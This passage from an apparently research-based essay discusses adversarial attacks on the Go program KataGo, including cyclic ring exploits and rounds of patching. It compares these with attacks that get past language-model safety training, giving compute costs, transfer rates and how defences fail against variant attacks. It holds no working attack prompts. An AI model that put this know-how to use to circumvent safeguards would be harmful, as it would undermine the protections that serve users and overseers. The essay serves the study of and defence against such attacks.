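In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains why adding examples has not solved the problem. Because self-play produces so few rings, the network evaluates them using patterns learned from ordinary groups. One such pattern concerns eyes, the enclosed points that keep a group alive. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by checking who controls the points diagonally next to it. A group that forms a ring can survive with two eyes that look false by this test.

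Fights around rings also differ in how many liberties each group has, whether the groups share any, how large the eyes are, and whether three or four groups are involved instead of two. Together these factors produce a huge number of cases. Hand-made examples can teach the network to handle most of them, but some combination will still go wrong. People, by contrast, often understand the idea after a few examples.

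The nine-round experiment fits this explanation well. The first adversary put a living group inside the ring, the second put in a very large one, and later adversaries used small groups or repeated captures. The ninth used a tiny diamond of stones. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, who can capture the group inside before losing the ring, but KataGo had to learn the variants more or less separately. The gift attack, which involves no ring, must have another cause.

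Wu does not say how many variants remain, or whether a defender could eventually eliminate them all. If they were running out, new attacks should take more compute. The nine-round experiment shows some sign of this. The first two adversaries took 238 and 439 GPU-days to reach 1,024 victim visits, while the ninth took 1,005 GPU-days to reach 512. The comparison is rough because the team had made the victim's settings tougher by then. The three cyclic attacks on Wu's patched networks show no such increase.

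### KataGo in 2026

Wu tells Go Magic that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". The last published attack on an official KataGo network appears to be the one on the 18-block network from May 2024, and the program has changed considerably since then. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger 28-block series released that month because they would have had to adapt their software. In July 2026, the strongest reliably rated network on KataGo's training site had 40 blocks.

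KataGo has since adopted transformers as well. KataGo's May release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list experimental support for training them, but the playing program could not yet run them. By early August, KataGo had released transformer networks, and AI Sensei, an online service for analysing Go games, had switched to the strongest one. AI Sensei reports stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights.

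There seems to be no published test of these networks on ring positions. The earlier transformer program was defeated, so the new design may not fix the weakness. But that program was far weaker than KataGo and trained without Wu's added positions, so the new networks could be considerably harder to beat.

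## 2024–2026: does the attacker's advantage extend beyond Go

### Defining robustness in terms of compute

To compare KataGo with other systems, researchers need a measure of robustness that doesn't depend on one particular attack. Tseng and colleagues propose training-compute robustness, the least compute that could train an adversary to beat a victim at a chosen rate. The adversary may use no more compute per move than the victim does. For a victim *v* and a level *p*,

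R_p(v) = the minimum of C(a) over all adversaries *a* that win at least a share 1 − p of their games against *v*

where C(a) is the compute used to train the adversary. At the 50% level, the adversary has to win half its games. At the 3% level, it has to win 97%. Dividing R by the victim's own training compute gives the relative robustness, which corresponds to the compute ratio of the best possible attack.

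Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so experiments can only give an upper bound on relative robustness. The original cyclic attack shows that KataGo's relative robustness at the 3% level, with 4,096 visits, is at most about 10%. The same adversary had already won 64.6% of its games against the patched KataGo after 750 GPU-days, so that program's relative robustness at the 50% level is at most about 3.5%. Failed attacks, however many, give no lower bound, because the fresh adversaries that stalled against KataGo after nine rounds of defence may just have trained in the wrong way.

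The relative 50% level can never exceed 1, because an attacker could repeat the victim's training and get an equally strong program, which would win half its games against the victim. The attack on the transformer program, with its ratio of 467%, therefore used far more compute than necessary to win half the games. Retraining the transformer would have taken 563 GPU-days instead of 2,632, although the resulting program would have won only half its games instead of 78%.

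An attacker who can copy the victim's weights needs no training compute to reach a 50% win rate. Anyone can download KataGo's weights, so the gray-box restriction is only a rule of the experiment. The rule keeps the measure informative, because a copy that wins half its games reveals no weakness. The limit on compute per move excludes the pass attack, whose ratio is 0.13%, because that adversary used 600 visits per move against a victim that played without search.

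### Why beating one opponent can take so little

An adversary has a narrower task than its victim. Once the victim is frozen, it becomes part of the environment, and the game becomes a single-player problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. The best solution to this problem is called a best response. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of their study of AlphaZero, shows how much this task differs from playing well. One test program played Leduc poker, a very small poker variant, almost perfectly. Against a weak opponent, it won only 30% of what a best response could have won, while an adversary trained against that opponent won 93%.

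The attacker also needs only a single flaw, even if it hardly ever matters in ordinary play. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, David Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in less than 0.1% of normal games. The adversary creates one in nearly every game.

This is also why exploitability alone is a poor measure of a program's quality. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest looking at how much training it takes to find the exploit, which is the idea behind the compute ratio.

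A narrower task can still be hard. The same team also attacked a chess program at several points in its training. They beat the version from 50,000 training steps, but not those from 100,000 steps or more, even though the program was far from the strongest in chess. They think the adversary never won, and so had nothing to learn from. The attack on KataGo avoided this problem by training first against older, weaker networks, which an attacker may not always have.

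Earlier attacks on programs trained by self-play suggest that a ratio of 10–14% is not unusually low. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) notes that the 2020 attack on simulated robots took 3% of the timesteps (individual moments of play) used to train the victims. In the paper's own experiments with Laser Tag, a simple game in which two players try to hit each other with light beams, attacks took just under 60% on average, and some victims were much harder to beat than others. These figures measure experience rather than compute. The closest equivalent for KataGo is the number of games, and its adversary used less than 2% as many. It is more surprising that such an attack worked on a program so far above human level, even when KataGo searched deeply.

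### Whether Go should have been easy to defend

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go is a favourable domain for building a robust system. KataGo's average play is far better than any human's. An attacker can only make legal moves, whereas someone attacking a language model can type almost anything. Go is also a contest with one winner, so perfect play would be both the strongest and the most robust. In other domains, making a system more robust can make it worse at its normal work. Finally, the defenders knew which attack they had to stop. If robustness is this hard in Go, Tseng and colleagues expect it to be harder elsewhere.

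Wang and colleagues add that KataGo's search resembles techniques that can make other AI systems more reliable, such as having them simulate alternatives and review their own output. The cyclic attack worked despite KataGo's search.

The failure looks worse by another standard in the 2024 paper, human robustness. A system fails this test if an ordinarily skilled person could take over at some point and consistently do much better. Every defended program in the study failed, because even an amateur could have stopped the attacks that beat it. A defence could fail this test even if new attacks took a great deal of compute.

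Self-play may produce unusually fragile programs, so the argument from Go to other systems has a weak point. In the discussion where Wu gave the estimate about rings, Wang and colleagues mention that some specialists consider it "textbook level material" that simple self-play fails to produce unexploitable programs. KataGo learned almost entirely from games against itself, while language models learn from a wide range of human writing. If self-play is the cause, a system with more varied training might not share the weakness.

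Language models have weaknesses too. In the OpenAI study *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) note that attackers had found ways around the safety training of every leading model. So a capable system can be exploitable without self-play, but self-play may still explain why KataGo fails in this particular way and why beating it takes the amount of compute it does.

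Another objection is that the victim was frozen, whereas a company that offers its model only over the internet could limit queries, look for suspicious ones, or update the model during an attack. Tseng and colleagues suggested defences of this kind for Go but did not test them. These defences would not protect a program that attackers can run on their own computers.

An attacker can sometimes get around query limits by preparing the attack on a similar system, just as some of the Go adversaries won games against programs they had never trained on. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk Under Pressure* that attacks prepared on one open language model worked on another for 15% of harmful requests, so query limits make attacks less reliable but don't rule them out.

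Defenders might also win by patching, because in Go, patching a known attack took far less compute than finding a new one. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. This would require methods that find attacks with far less compute. Attackers could use those methods too, unless the defender kept them secret or found all the attacks first.

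A defender may not need full robustness. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, where a system counts as secure if breaking it takes more effort than an attacker can realistically put in. By that standard, the absolute cost of an attack matters more than its ratio to the cost of training. If training cost a billion dollars and an attack took 10% as much compute, the attack would cost about $100 million, which very few attackers could pay. This is less reassuring for language models, where the ratio can be far lower than in Go.

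### Evidence from language models

People who attack language models usually search for a prompt that makes the model break its rules, rather than training an adversary. They often repeat the search for each new request. Ehghaghi and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations used by three types of attack. The most compute-intensive type, which requires access to the model's weights, needed about 400 trillion operations per request to succeed on half the requests to Qwen2.5 7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights.

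The attack's compute can be roughly compared with the compute used to train the model, as was done for Go. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. Qwen2.5's developers used 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 7.6 × 10²³ operations. The attack on one request therefore takes about one two-billionth of the training compute, and a million such attacks would take about 0.05%. The comparison is loose because each search yields only one forbidden answer, while KataGo's adversary can win repeatedly, and because the attackers in Go did not use KataGo's weights. But it shows that an attack can take far less compute than training the system it targets.

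Larger models took more compute to attack, but the increase depended on the method. Between the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, the compute needed to reach 50% success rose 20-fold for the compute-intensive attack and 2.8-fold for a less intensive one based on ready-made templates. Training compute rises about 14-fold over the same range if both models are trained on the same amount of text. Relative to training compute, the compute needed therefore rose slightly for the compute-intensive attack and fell to about a fifth for the template attack.

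More training did not reliably make models harder to attack either. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model, after successive stages of training. It was most resistant after the first stage that taught it to follow instructions, and two later stages made it easier to attack. In such cases, the compute ratio falls because the victim has used more compute and the attack needs less.

These measurements cover only the attacker's compute. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues measured the defender's compute as well. They mostly studied classifiers with up to about 12 billion parameters, which sort text into categories such as spam and not spam. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked the current model, added the attack texts to a pool whether or not they had succeeded, and trained the model on a mixture of texts from the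 pool and normal texts. They then measured how much compute an attacker needed to reach a fixed success rate.

Their main result concerns how the two costs grow together. If D is the compute spent on adversarial training and A is the compute an attacker needs to keep the same success rate, their results roughly follow

A ∝ D^s

with *s* below 1 for every model size. When the defender doubles D, the attacker has to increase A by a factor of 2^s, which is less than double. If *s* were 0.5, for example, the attacker could match a fourfold increase in defence with a twofold increase in attack.

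The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. If this continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. That is an extrapolation from fairly small models, and the clearest evidence comes from the spam task. Larger models needed fewer training examples to become equally robust, but more total compute.

The compute figures in this study cover different things from those for Go. Howe and colleagues count the attacker's compute separately for each text, and the defender's compute covers only adversarial training, including the search for attacks to train on. The nearest equivalent in Go is the additional compute for each new attack compared with that for each new patch, not the 10–14%. The exponent *s* describes only how compute requirements grow, so an attacker can have an advantage by this measure and still need a great deal of compute.

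As with KataGo's patches, a defence that worked well against familiar attacks could fail against a variation. Adversarial training against text added at the end of a message gave larger models some protection when the attacker inserted the text slightly earlier, but no model was reliably protected when the attacker put it at the beginning. Howe and colleagues note that using less compute to find attacks for training, or combining several defences, might shift the advantage towards the defender.

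Defenders can also use more compute while the system is running. For Go, Tseng and colleagues define inference-compute robustness as how quickly a victim's win rate rises as it uses more compute per move. KataGo does well on this measure against the gift attack but badly against the original cyclic attack, which still worked at ten million visits.

Zaremba and colleagues found a similar split when they let two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, think for longer. On tasks with clear rules, such as solving arithmetic problems despite misleading instructions, the success rate of attacks often fell towards zero, without any adversarial training. Extra thinking helped less on requests where the safety rules were ambiguous, because attackers could find wordings that did not clearly break the rules. The researchers measured the attacker's effort in prompt length, number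 of attempts or optimisation steps, so there is no ratio to compare with KataGo's.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed this benefit for smaller open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, but found that longer reasoning made models less robust if the attacker could access the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra compute helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for example after adversarial training. KataGo fits this pattern. Extra search did little to stop the original attack, but after nine rounds of defence it largely stopped new adversaries.

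### Training methods meant to be harder to exploit

Self-play may be part of the problem, so Czempin and Gleave trained a program against a population of opponents instead of a copy of itself, to expose it to a wider range of strategies. In Laser Tag, they used populations of 20 to 80, and new adversaries generally needed more training to win. In Simple Push, where one player tries to work out which of two targets the other is protecting, two opponents were enough to stop adversaries from doing better than ordinary self-play opponents.

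The defence requires much more training, however, because every opponent trains for as long as the main program. A population of *n* opponents therefore multiplies the total by n + 1. In Laser Tag, 20 opponents bring it to 525 million timesteps, compared with 25 million for self-play. Czempin and Gleave trained each adversary for at most 50 million timesteps, so any that succeeded used less than 10% of the defender's total. For self-play, the figure was just under 60%. The defence increased the compute needed for an attack, yet the measure used for KataGo, the ratio of the attacker's compute to the victim's, would fall and make the victim look easier to attack.

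Other methods aim directly for an unexploitable strategy, or Nash equilibrium. *ApproxED* (2023) trains programs to reduce an estimate of their own exploitability, but its tests used games much simpler than Go. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues considered that approach computationally intractable for Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. Their program, DeepNash, still learns by self-play, but its reward includes a penalty for straying too far from a reference strategy. Once training settles, the result becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In an idealised version, these steps provably lead to an equilibrium.

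DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players and more than 97% of its games against earlier programs. KataGo also had an excellent record against ordinary opponents before anyone trained an adversary against it, so these results are weak evidence of how DeepNash would do in the worst case. The proof doesn't establish that either, because the real program uses a neural network that only approximates the idealised method. Perolat and colleagues do not report training an adversary against the finished program, and there seems to be no published estimate of the compute needed to beat it that way. Tseng and colleagues list the method as a promising route to a robust Go program, but nobody appears to have tested it on Go at KataGo's level.
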